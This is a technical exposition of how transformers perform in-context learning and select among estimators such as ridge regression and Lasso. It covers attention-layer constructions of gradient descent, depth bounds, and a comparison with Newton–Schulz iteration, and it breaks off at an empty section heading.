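# How sequence models learn to choose a learning algorithm from examples

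## In-context learning and the problem of choosing an algorithm

In-context learning means making predictions on a new task from examples in the prompt (the model's input sequence), without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The model is usually a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. The same trained model can behave like different learning algorithms on different prompts, even though the prompts don't name one. Researchers call this in-context algorithm selection. It is useful because different kinds of data need different algorithms, even when the data look alike.

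Two small prompts with the same inputs illustrate the point. Each prompt gives two examples, each pairing three input numbers with one output number (the label), and then a query whose label the model has to predict.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Label of (1, 2, 1) | 3 | 4 |
| Label of (2, −1, 1) | 6 | 2 |
| Hidden rule | three times the first number | sum of all three numbers |
| Correct label of the query (1, 1, 2) | 3 | 4 |
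| Lasso's prediction | 3.00 | 2.80 |
| Ridge regression's prediction | 4.54 | 3.83 |

Lasso and ridge regression are two standard ways of fitting a linear rule, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Two examples are too few to determine three weights, so infinitely many linear rules fit each prompt perfectly, and the two methods return different ones. The table gives their predictions when both use a penalty close to zero. Prompt A has a sparse rule, in which most weights are zero. Lasso returns the correct weights, (3, 0, 0), while ridge regression spreads the weight over all three inputs, as (2.23, −0.26, 1.29), and overshoots. Prompt B has a dense rule, in which every input counts, and ridge regression comes closer, with (1.09, 1.03, 0.86) against Lasso's (1.6, 1.2, 0). To do well on both prompts, a model has to use the labels to tell the two cases apart, since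 the first input alone accounts for both labels in prompt A, but no single input does in prompt B.

### Learning a function from a prompt

Garg and colleagues (2022) introduced the standard experimental setup in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* To build a prompt, they draw random inputs and a random function $f$, such as a linear function $f(x) = w \cdot x$ with random weights $w$. The prompt lists $x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2)$ and so on, and ends with a query input. Each prompt uses a new function, so the model has to work out the weights from the pairs rather than recall them from an earlier prompt.

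Their model had the design of GPT-2, an early language model, but they trained it from scratch on such prompts and never on text. It was small by current standards, with 12 layers, 8 attention heads and 9.5 million parameters, and training took 500,000 steps. If $P^i$ stands for the part of a prompt that contains $i$ complete pairs and the next input $x_{i+1}$, and $M_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$, training looks for the weights that minimise

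$$\mathbb{E}\left(\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k} \ell\big(M_\theta(P^i),\, f(x_{i+1})\big)\right),$$

where $\ell$ measures the error of one prediction, such as its square, and the average runs over random functions and inputs. The sum over $i$ means that the model practises at every prompt length, from no examples at all up to $k$.

Garg and colleagues trained a separate model for each task family, which is a set of tasks generated by the same kind of rule. One family consisted of sparse linear functions with 20 inputs, only three of which had non-zero weights. The model trained on this family predicted about as accurately as Lasso. Plain least squares, the right method for dense functions without noise, is not optimal for these sparse functions. The model had therefore learned some way to exploit sparsity, though its similar accuracy does not prove that it performs the same computation as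 Lasso. It did not have to choose between algorithms, because it needed only one that suited its own family.

### An outer loop and an inner loop

Training of this kind is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn, and has two loops. In the outer loop, an ordinary training procedure changes the network's weights over many thousands of tasks. The inner loop takes place within the forward pass, the single run of the network from input to output, where only the network's activations change from one task to another. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced the language model GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called this inner loop "in-context learning". They left open whether a language model learns a task anew from the prompt or recognises one it met in training, and their term covers both.

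*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) gives a testable definition of a supervised learning algorithm: any map from a dataset and a query to a prediction that improves as the dataset grows. To see whether a transformer could acquire one, Kirsch and colleagues made many tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by scrambling the pixels with random projections and shuffling the labels. With few training tasks, the network memorised them and gained nothing from examples in the prompt. With more, it learned to identify which of the training tasks it had been given. It improved on unseen tasks only when trained on at least 8,192 tasks. Such a network, trained only on digits, reached 62% accuracy on pictures of clothing after 99 examples, compared with 51% for a classifier that stochastic gradient descent updated after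 each example.

The two loops need not run the same algorithm. The outer loop in these experiments always runs some version of gradient descent. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of how neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways, notes that the inner algorithm may have a different learning rate or update rule, or a bias that the outer one lacks. Because much of the research asks whether the inner loop also runs gradient descent, "gradient descent" below refers to the inner loop unless otherwise noted.

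The outer loop contributes knowledge of what the tasks have in common. Magen and Vardi (2025), in *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification*, proved this for a simplified transformer. Their tasks have inputs of $d$ numbers, but the direction that separates the two classes lies in a smaller, $k$-dimensional space that all the tasks share. A learner with only the new task's examples needs a number of examples proportional to $d$. After training on enough related tasks, the transformer needs a number proportional to $k$ (up to logarithmic factors), which is nearly as few as a learner would need if it knew the shared space from the start.

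### Four estimators

An estimator is a rule that maps a dataset to an answer. The four that matter most here all compute a weight vector $w$ by minimising some quantity over the $n$ examples in the prompt. The formulas follow *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023).

Least squares minimises the squared error and nothing else:

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2 .$$

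Least squares suits linear data with little noise and at least as many examples as input variables. With fewer examples, many weight vectors fit equally well, and the usual convention is to choose the shortest.

Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights:

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j^2 .$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the penalty pulls the weights towards zero, and noisier data require a larger $\lambda$. If the true weights are independent Gaussians with variance $1/d$, and the labels carry Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, then ridge regression with $\lambda = d\sigma^2/n$ is the Bayes predictor, the predictor with the lowest possible average error when tasks come from a known distribution. Changing $\lambda$ changes the predictions, so each value defines a different estimator. A model given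 prompts with several noise levels therefore has to select an estimator for each prompt, even if it only uses ridge regression.

Lasso penalises the absolute size of the weights:

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j| .$$

The ridge penalty pulls each weight toward zero in proportion to the weight's size, so the pull fades as the weight shrinks and rarely makes it exactly zero. Lasso's pull stays the same however small the weight is, so it sets many weights to exactly zero. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) explains that this lets Lasso identify the relevant inputs even when there are far more inputs than examples, provided the inputs meet certain conditions. The advantage depends on sparsity. Chernozhukov and colleagues (2024) note in *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* that ridge regression can easily outperform Lasso when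 the weights are all small and none dominates.

Logistic regression is for labels that are classes, coded 0 and 1. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\log\big(1+e^{\,w \cdot x_i}\big) - y_i\,(w \cdot x_i)\Big)$$

and turns the result into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-w \cdot x})$, that a new input belongs to class 1.

### Gradient descent and Newton's method

These formulas define each estimator's answer as a minimum but don't include a way to find it. A step-by-step procedure for computing that answer is called a solver. Least squares and ridge regression have closed-form solutions, which need a matrix inverse. Lasso has no closed-form solution, as *lassopack* (2019), a paper on software for these methods, points out.

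Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the slope of the error $L$:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\,\nabla L(w_k),$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient (the slope in every direction) and $\eta$ the step size. Its weakness is uneven curvature. The step has to be short enough not to overshoot where the error curves most steeply, and then progress is slow where the error surface is nearly flat. The condition number measures the unevenness:

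$$\kappa = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}},$$

the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. At a condition number of 1,000, a step that exactly suits the steepest direction covers a thousandth of the remaining distance in the flattest one.

Newton's method also uses the curvature. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, which lengthens the step in flat directions and shortens it in steep ones:

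$$w_{k+1} = w_k - H^{-1}\,\nabla L(w_k).$$

For least squares a single exact step of this kind lands on the answer, and the whole difficulty lies in the inverse. Iterative Newton, also known as Newton–Schulz, builds that inverse up by repeated multiplication. In the notation of Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, $X$ is the matrix with one example's inputs in each row, $y$ the list of labels, and $S = X^\top X$. The method starts with $M_0$, a small multiple of $S$, and repeats

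$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k X^\top y .$$

If $S$ is the number 4 instead of a matrix, the target is its inverse, 0.25. Starting from a guess of 0.1, the procedure gives 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499. Each step squares the relative error, so Newton's method needs far fewer steps than gradient descent on badly conditioned problems.

### What a transformer layer computes

A transformer represents each item in the prompt as a vector, the item's hidden state, and updates all the hidden states layer by layer. Each layer has two parts. The attention layer moves information between positions:

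$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \sum_{m}\sum_{j} a_m(h_i, h_j)\, V_m h_j .$$

Here $h_i$ is the hidden state at position $i$, the index $m$ runs over the attention heads, and $V_m$ is a matrix of trained weights. The factor $a_m$, which the network computes from the two hidden states, sets how much position $j$ contributes to position $i$. In models of the GPT type, $j$ runs only over positions up to $i$, so a prediction can never draw on later labels. The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, a small ordinary neural network) then transforms each hidden state separately:

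$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + W_2\,\phi(W_1 h_i),$$

where $\phi$ replaces negative numbers by zero in the simplest version. After the last layer, a readout turns the hidden state at the query into a prediction.

Both updates add something to the existing hidden state, so each layer can refine the previous layer's result. Attention also sums over the examples, as the gradient of the squared error does, which lets a layer act as one step of a learning algorithm. Proofs about such layers often simplify the attention formula. For example, Bai and colleagues replace the usual softmax function, which makes the contributions to each position add up to one, with a function that sets negative values to zero.

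### The algorithm selection problem

Choosing an algorithm to fit the data is an older problem than neural networks that learn in context. Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, gave it its classical form, with five ingredients: a set of problems, features that one can measure on each problem, a set of algorithms, a measure of performance, and a map from features to algorithms. The task is to find a map that makes performance as high as possible. COSEAL's *Algorithm Selection*, a page by a research group in this field, condenses it to a search for the map $s$ that optimises

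$$\mathbb{E}_{i \sim \mathcal{D}}\; m\big(i, s(i)\big),$$

the average performance $m$ of the selected algorithm $s(i)$ over problem instances $i$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$.

Choosing an algorithm for each problem can improve results substantially. At the 2014 SAT Competition, a contest for programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true, the best of 35 solvers solved 77% of 300 problems. Always choosing the best solver for each problem would have raised this to 92%.

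In-context algorithm selection fits Rice's scheme with some changes. The problem is the dataset in the prompt, the candidates, or base algorithms, might be Lasso and ridge regression, and performance is accuracy on the query. In the classical version, a person lists the algorithms and decides which features to compute. A transformer is given neither, so training has to produce the features, the algorithms and the map from one to the other in a single set of weights. Researchers then have to infer all three from the model's behaviour or hidden states.

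The no-free-lunch theorems show why COSEAL's formula needs the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with someone who guesses on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories, and averaged over all of them, every guessing rule is wrong half the time. So no algorithm, and no method of selecting algorithms, is better than another if all possible worlds count equally. This does not make all algorithms equally good in practice. Wolpert, who published the original theorems, writes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that they are not an argument for the uniform distribution, and that performance depends on how well an algorithm is aligned with the problems it actually meets. The theorems also do not rule out a single learner that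 adapts. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real datasets share a lot of simple structure, and they found that a learner which picks among many algorithms by cross-validation (testing each on data held back from fitting) loses little to overfitting. For a transformer, the relevant distribution is the pretraining mixture, meaning the task families it was trained on and their proportions. A transformer that selects algorithms well on that mixture is not guaranteed to do so on other kinds of prompts.

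### Choosing an estimator and choosing a solver

Rice's word "algorithm" can mean an estimator or a solver. The choice of estimator changes the answer, while the choice of solver mainly changes how long it takes to compute. On prompt A at the start of this section, Lasso predicts 3.00 and ridge regression predicts 4.54, and more computation would not make them agree. Gradient descent and iterative Newton, applied to the least-squares problem of prompt A, both end at the shortest weight vector that fits the examples and predict 4.54, provided gradient descent starts from zero weights.

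If gradient descent stops early, as it may have to in a transformer with a fixed number of layers, it can look much like ridge regression to an observer who has only the predictions. In a direction where the error has curvature $c$, $k$ steps of gradient descent from zero with step size $\eta$ recover a fraction $1-(1-\eta c)^k$ of the least-squares solution. Ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ recovers $c/(c+\lambda)$. The predictions can be similar because both fractions are smallest in the flattest directions.

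Choosing an estimator and choosing a solver need separate evidence, because a model could change estimators from prompt to prompt while its layers carry out the same kind of solver throughout. Bai and colleagues study how one transformer selects among estimators, applying different ridge penalties to prompts with different noise, or linear regression to one prompt and logistic regression to another. Fu and colleagues study which solver the successive layers of a trained transformer most resemble on linear regression. Experiments give much stronger support for learned choice among estimators than for the idea that one model runs gradient descent on one prompt and Newton's method on the next.

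## How transformer layers can carry out gradient descent, ridge regression and Lasso

A transformer can select only among algorithms that its layers can run. Researchers usually show that the layers can run an algorithm by construction, which means choosing weights and proving that a network with those weights carries out the algorithm on any suitable prompt. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) gave such a proof for one gradient step on the ridge regression objective, which took several layers. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gave a simpler construction for squared error that needs only one attention layer per step.

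### One attention layer as one gradient step

The construction stores each example in a single token $e_j = (x_j, y_j)$, where a token is the vector at one position of the prompt. The last token holds the input whose label the model has to predict, with 0 in place of the label. Von Oswald and colleagues call it the test token, which avoids confusion with the "queries" in attention.

An attention head multiplies each token by three weight matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The dot product of the query at position $j$ with the key at position $i$ is a score, which sets how much of value $i$ the head adds to token $j$. Standard attention passes the scores through a softmax. Von Oswald and colleagues leave it out, which gives linear attention:

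$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,(k_i \cdot q_j).$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples and $P$ is a further weight matrix that rescales the result. If gradient descent starts from zero weights, the matrices have simple jobs. Those for queries and keys keep the input and erase the label, so the score is $x_i \cdot x_j$, a measure of how similar the two inputs are. The value matrix erases the input and flips the sign of the label, giving $(0, -y_i)$. The matrix $P$ multiplies everything by $\eta/N$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The label entry of token $j$ therefore changes by

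$$-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_j) \;=\; -\Big(\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i\Big)\cdot x_j .$$

The gradient of the squared error is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$. At $w = 0$ this equals $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$, so the expression in large brackets is the weight change $\Delta w$ from one gradient step, with attention's sum over tokens serving as the gradient's sum over examples.

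The layer subtracts the new prediction, $\Delta w \cdot x_j$, from every label entry without storing $\Delta w$ itself. In the example tokens, this leaves the residual, which is the label minus the prediction. The test token's label entry started at 0 and is now $-\Delta w \cdot x_{\text{test}}$, so the readout only flips the sign. A second layer can repeat the operation with the residuals as labels, which amounts to continuing gradient descent from the weights reached so far.

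### Two data points worked by hand

Suppose the prompt contains the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ and asks for the label of 3. The hidden rule is $y = 2x$, so the answer is 6. Let $\eta = 0.2$, so $\eta/N = 0.1$.

The test token's query is 3 and the two keys are 1 and 2, so the scores are 3 and 6. The values are −2 and −4, so their weighted sum is $3 \times (-2) + 6 \times (-4) = -30$. Multiplying by 0.1 gives −3, and flipping the sign gives a prediction of 3. Ordinary gradient descent gives the same prediction. The gradient at $w = 0$ is $-(1 \times 2 + 2 \times 4)/2 = -5$, the step moves $w$ to 1, and $1 \times 3 = 3$. Further layers with the same weights bring the prediction closer to 6.

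| | Label entry, example 1 | Label entry, example 2 | Label entry, test token | Implied weight $w$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 1 | 3 |
| After layer 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| After layer 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −5.25 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

The curvature here is 2.5, so each layer multiplies the error by $1 - 0.2 \times 2.5 = 0.5$. Only the example tokens may supply keys and values, because from the second layer on, the test token holds a non-zero number in its label entry, which would enter the sum as if it were a real label.

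Prompts often list inputs and labels as separate tokens, as in the experiments of Garg and colleagues, so the network first has to pair each input with its label. Von Oswald and colleagues construct an attention layer that copies each label to the token of its input, and Bai and colleagues pair them using two layers of three heads each.

### The best single layer is a preconditioned gradient step

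Two papers from 2023 examined whether training a single linear-attention layer would favour weights that carry out gradient descent over all others. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that it would for noisy linear data with standard Gaussian inputs, because the layer with the lowest average error takes exactly one gradient step, with a particular step size.

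In their proof, the training loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's implied weight vector and the ridge regression solution, which is the Bayes predictor for this data. Training therefore moves the layer towards ridge regression. But the ridge solution involves the inverse of a matrix built from the inputs. A single linear layer can only add and multiply a few input terms, so it can't compute that inverse, and the closest it can get to the ridge solution is one gradient step.

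The optimum changes when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. It is then a step of preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix $A$, the preconditioner, before moving:

$$w \leftarrow w - A\,\nabla L(w).$$

Newton's method is the special case $A = H^{-1}$, where $A$ is computed anew for each dataset. In a linear-attention layer, $A$ is part of the trained weights, so it stays the same for every prompt.

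Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, worked out the best $A$ for labels without noise. In a direction where the inputs have variance $s_i$, it multiplies the gradient by

$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\,s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k s_k},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples in the prompt. With many examples this approaches $1/s_i$, which evens out the curvature. With few, the second term in the denominator holds the step back, much as a ridge penalty would. Take two directions with variances 100 and 1. The inverse variances are 0.01 and 1, but at $n = 10$ the formula gives 0.0083 and 0.089. The layer moves cautiously in the flat direction because ten examples may have a quite different spread from the training average.

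How the labels are generated matters much less. Mahankali and colleagues replaced the linear rule with nonlinear ones, including random neural networks, and the best layer still took one gradient step on a linear regression problem. A single linear-attention layer therefore cannot choose between algorithms. Training adapts it to the typical inputs, and it then applies the same algorithm to every prompt.

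Ahn and colleagues show that a stack of $L$ linear-attention layers can perform $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent, each with its own matrix. Their results on which weights minimize the training loss are more limited. For two layers, they prove that gradient descent with a separate step size for each coordinate is optimal, but only among weights of a restricted form and for evenly spread inputs. For deeper networks, they prove only that some critical points of the training loss, where the loss is flat but not necessarily lowest, correspond to preconditioned gradient descent.

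### L steps in L + 1 layers

Bai and colleagues' construction handles many more loss functions. Each token contains its input and label, a slot for the current weight vector $w$, the constant 1 and a marker that distinguishes examples from the test token. Every token holds the same $w$, which starts at zero, and each layer updates it with one gradient step.

For squared error, the attention score equals the residual. The query contains $w$ and −1, the key contains $x_j$ and $y_j$, and their dot product is $w \cdot x_j - y_j$. The value is $x_j$ times the negative step size, so the sum of the values over examples, weighted by the scores, is the gradient step.

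Bai and colleagues' attention uses the ReLU function, $\sigma(t) = \max(t, 0)$, in place of the softmax, so a single head would leave out every example whose current prediction is too low. Two heads solve this because $t = \sigma(t) - \sigma(-t)$, so one can handle positive residuals and the other negative ones. In the worked example, both residuals at $w = 0$ are negative, −2 and −4. The second head supplies $0.1 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 1$, and the slot for $w$ changes from 0 to 1 in all three tokens. The marker adds a large negative amount to the test token's score, so the ReLU removes that token from the sum.

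After $L$ such layers, one more layer multiplies $w$ by the test input to produce the prediction, so $L$ steps require $L + 1$ layers.

For other losses, the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction takes the place of the residual. If it is a curved function, the layer approximates it by a sum of ReLU functions, with one head for each. Suppose that this approximation is never off by more than $\delta$ and that no input is longer than $B_x$. The prediction after $L$ layers then differs from that of exact gradient descent by at most

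$$\delta\, L\, \eta\, B_x^2 .$$

Bai and colleagues show that the error grows only in proportion to the number of layers when the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys. On such a loss, a gradient step of moderate size never moves two weight vectors further apart, so later layers don't magnify earlier errors, and each layer adds at most its own. Without convexity, the bound can grow exponentially with depth.

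### Ridge regression, and what κ and ε do to the depth

The ridge penalty adds $\lambda w$ to the gradient. A third head takes care of it by subtracting $\eta\lambda w$ from the slot for $w$. The ReLU sums are exact for squared error, so the network reproduces gradient descent without any approximation error, and the only inaccuracy comes from stopping after finitely many steps. Bai and colleagues prove that at most three heads per layer and

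$$\left\lceil 2\kappa \log\frac{B_x B_w}{2\varepsilon} \right\rceil + 1$$

layers bring the prediction within $\varepsilon$ of exact ridge regression. The brackets mean rounding up, the logarithm is natural, and the ridge solution must have length at most $B_w/2$. The condition number is $\kappa = (\beta + \lambda)/(\alpha + \lambda)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are lower and upper bounds on the curvature of the squared error.

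The formula follows from how fast gradient descent converges. Each step multiplies the bound on the distance to the solution by $e^{-1/(2\kappa)}$. That distance is at most $B_w/2$ at the start and has to fall to $\varepsilon/B_x$, which takes $2\kappa\log(B_xB_w/(2\varepsilon))$ steps. The number of layers is proportional to $\kappa$ but grows only logarithmically in $1/\varepsilon$. The table gives the depth for $B_xB_w = 20$.

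| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 1 | 11 layers | 15 layers | 20 layers |
| κ = 10 | 94 layers | 140 layers | 186 layers |
| κ = 100 | 923 layers | 1,383 layers | 1,844 layers |

At $\kappa = 10$, each additional decimal place of accuracy requires 46 more layers. A tenfold increase in $\kappa$ requires a network about ten times as deep, which is why constructions based on Newton's method are attractive.

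The ridge penalty reduces the depth needed because it lowers the condition number. With curvatures between 0.01 and 1, least squares has a condition number of 100, while ridge regression with $\lambda = 0.1$ has one of $1.1/0.11 = 10$.

These depths are guaranteed to be enough in the worst case the bounds allow, and an easier prompt needs fewer steps. The construction also works for GPT-style models, which predict a label at every position. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) gives a version that runs ridge regression at all positions at once, using the examples seen up to each position, and still needs only three heads per gradient step.

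### Lasso by shrinking

Lasso's penalty has a kink at zero, where the gradient doesn't exist. Proximal gradient descent avoids this problem by splitting each step into two parts. The first is an ordinary gradient step on the squared error alone. The second moves every weight towards zero by $\eta\lambda$, stopping at zero if the weight would cross it. With $\eta\lambda = 0.1$, the second part changes the weights (2.1, 0.05, −0.4) to (2.0, 0, −0.3).

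This division suits a transformer layer. Attention takes the gradient step, because that requires a sum over examples. The MLP does the shrinking, because that only requires the weight vector already stored in the token. For a single weight $u$, the shrunken value is

$$\sigma(u - \eta\lambda) - \sigma(-u - \eta\lambda),$$

a difference of two ReLU functions. The MLP adds its output to what is already there, so it must also remove the old value $u = \sigma(u) - \sigma(-u)$. Four ReLU units per weight are enough to do both exactly.

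Lasso needs at most two heads per layer but may need many more layers than ridge regression. Bai and colleagues' bound is $\lceil \beta B_w^2/\varepsilon \rceil + 1$ layers, where $\varepsilon$ now measures how far the Lasso objective is from its minimum. With $\beta = 1$ and $B_w = 2$, the bound is 41 layers for an accuracy of 0.1 and 401 for an accuracy of 0.01. Each extra decimal place multiplies the depth by about ten, whereas for ridge regression it adds a fixed number of layers. The two differ because the Lasso bound does not use $\kappa$. With fewer examples than inputs, the squared error is flat in some directions, so $\alpha$ is zero and gradient descent is no longer guaranteed to make fast progress.

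When only $s$ of the $d$ weights are non-zero and the noise has variance $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$, a more careful analysis shows that the constructed transformer's expected squared error exceeds the noise variance by an amount of order $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2\, s\log(d)/N$, compared with $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2\, d/N$ for least squares. The depth then depends on the size of the true weights relative to the noise and on the ratio $d/N$, rather than on a chosen accuracy. Even so, the 12-layer model that Garg and colleagues trained on sparse functions predicted about as well as Lasso, which suggests that trained networks either use a faster method or compute a less accurate solution.

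### Logistic regression

For logistic regression, the predicted probability minus the label replaces the residual. The probability follows an S-shaped curve, which a finite sum of ReLU functions can only approximate. The depth formula has the same form as for ridge regression, but the number of heads grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$. To reach the best possible statistical accuracy, Bai and colleagues' construction uses on the order of $d^3N$ heads per layer. With 20 inputs and 40 examples, that is 320,000 heads before constants and logarithmic factors, while Garg and colleagues' model had eight. The theorem proves that the computation is possible, but no realistic network could be doing it this way.

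Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, give a much more economical construction that uses standard softmax attention. They code the two classes as −1 and 1, write $z_i = y_i x_i$, and use the exponential loss $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{-w \cdot z_i}$, a close relative of the logistic loss. Dividing its gradient by the loss itself gives

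$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{e^{-w \cdot z_i}}{\sum_k e^{-w \cdot z_k}}\; z_i .$$

The fraction is a softmax of the scores $-w \cdot z_i$, so a softmax layer can take one step of this normalised gradient descent exactly. The examples that the current weights classify worst count the most in each step. As the number of layers grows, the direction of $w$ approaches that of the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes.

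In *Softmax ≥ Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) argue that in classification, softmax attention performs gradient descent with a step size that adapts to the prompt. It also compares inputs through a kernel, a similarity function more flexible than the dot product. Adapting the step size is a modest change within one solver, much less than switching between gradient descent and Newton's method.

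### From constructed weights to trained networks

Most of these constructions don't use softmax attention. Bai and colleagues use ReLU instead, which they regard as a technical convenience, and they cite experiments in which ReLU attention did as well as softmax on many language tasks. The difference still matters for the proofs because a softmax head gives every value a positive weight, so it can't directly weight each example by its residual, which may be negative.

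*NLAFormer* (Ma, Gao and Ng, 2025) works around this by adding a position with a very high score $C$, which absorbs nearly all the attention. Another position with a small score $z$ then receives a weight of about $e^{-C}(1 + z)$. Multiplying the values by $e^{C}$ leaves $1 + z$, and a second head subtracts the 1, so the result is proportional to $z$, as in linear attention. At $C = 10$ the multiplier is already about 22,000, and the useful signal is a small difference between nearly equal numbers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, cautions that the robustness of such algorithms at finite numerical precision is subtle.

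The larger gap is that these results show suitable weights exist without showing that training finds them. Bai and colleagues narrow this gap by bounding the error of a transformer trained on $n$ linear regression prompts of $N$ examples each. Its error exceeds that of the best linear rule by at most about $\kappa d/\sqrt{n} + d\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2/N$. But the theorem assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest loss on those prompts, and nobody has shown that ordinary training does this for deep networks.

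Stronger guarantees exist for single layers. Mahankali and colleagues cite a proof by Zhang and colleagues (2023) that an idealised form of gradient descent brings one linear-attention layer to its optimum. Zhang and Cao prove a similar result for their softmax layer, trained to imitate one ordinary gradient step, but the layer learns the normalised step instead. They then apply the trained layer repeatedly. Neither result covers training all the layers of a deep network at once from prediction errors alone.

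Each construction also implements only one estimator. The ridge penalty is part of an attention head and the Lasso penalty is part of the MLP, so the same $\lambda$ applies to every prompt. Bai and colleagues show that two constructed transformers can run side by side in one network, which has the heads of both and the depth of the deeper one. A single network can therefore compute ridge regression with several penalties, or both ridge regression and Lasso, on the same prompt, but it needs additional components to select among the answers.

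## Gradient descent or Newton's method: what trained transformers compute

A badly conditioned ridge regression problem can take hundreds of layers of gradient descent under the constructions in the previous section. Transformers trained on regression prompts have around a dozen layers, yet many come very close to the exact answer. This suggests that they use something faster than plain gradient descent. To identify the method, researchers compare the successive layers of a trained network with the successive steps of known solvers. The solvers all reach the same least-squares answer, so the comparison depends mainly on how fast each one gets there.

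### The speed gap

For least squares, the error that each solver leaves has a simple formula. Let $w^*$ be the least-squares solution, which satisfies $S w^* = X^\top y$. A gradient step on the summed squared error (halved) is

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\,(S w_k - X^\top y).$$

Subtracting $w^*$ from both sides shows that each step multiplies the distance to the solution by $I - \eta S$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Starting from zero weights, $k$ steps leave

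$$w^* - w_k = (I - \eta S)^k\, w^* .$$

Newton–Schulz improves an approximate inverse $M_k$ instead, and $I - M_k S$ measures how far it still is from the true inverse. Inserting the update $M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k$ gives

$$I - M_{k+1}S = I - 2M_kS + M_kSM_kS = (I - M_kS)^2 .$$

Each iteration therefore squares the error. If the method starts from $M_0 = \eta I$, then $I - M_kS = (I - \eta S)^{2^k}$. Its weights are $w_k = M_k X^\top y = M_k S w^*$, so

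$$w^* - w_k = (I - \eta S)^{2^k}\, w^* .$$

This is exactly the error that gradient descent leaves after $2^k$ steps of size $\eta$.

Suppose the curvature is 1 in one direction and 100 in another. The best fixed step size is $\eta = 2/101$, with which each step of gradient descent shrinks the error in both directions to 99/101 of its previous size. Reducing the error to a millionth of its original size takes 691 steps. Newton–Schulz takes 10 iterations, because $k$ iterations reduce the error as much as $2^k$ gradient descent steps, and $2^9 = 512$ is less than 691 while $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ is more.

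| Newton–Schulz iterations | Equivalent gradient steps | Fraction of the error left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.53 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.077 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.0060 |
| 9 | 512 | 0.000036 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.0000000013 |

With Newton–Schulz, half the iterations pass before the error has halved, and then the error falls rapidly. Gradient descent generally needs about $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps to reach a relative error of $\varepsilon$, and Newton–Schulz needs the base-2 logarithm of that number. For a condition number $\kappa$ of 10,000 and a relative error of $10^{-6}$, that is about 69,000 gradient steps or 17 Newton iterations.

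On an ordinary computer, Newton–Schulz loses much of this advantage because each iteration multiplies whole matrices, whereas gradient descent only multiplies a matrix by a vector. In a transformer, the main limit is the number of layers. A layer that multiplies two results of the previous layer can double the highest power of $S$ computed so far, whereas a plain gradient step raises it by only one.

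The starting point also affects the number of iterations. Fu and colleagues start from a multiple of $S$ rather than of $I$. This replaces $I - \eta S$ in the formula with $I - \alpha S^2$, which squares the condition number. With the best multiple of $S$, the example takes 17 iterations instead of 10.

### The layers of a trained transformer

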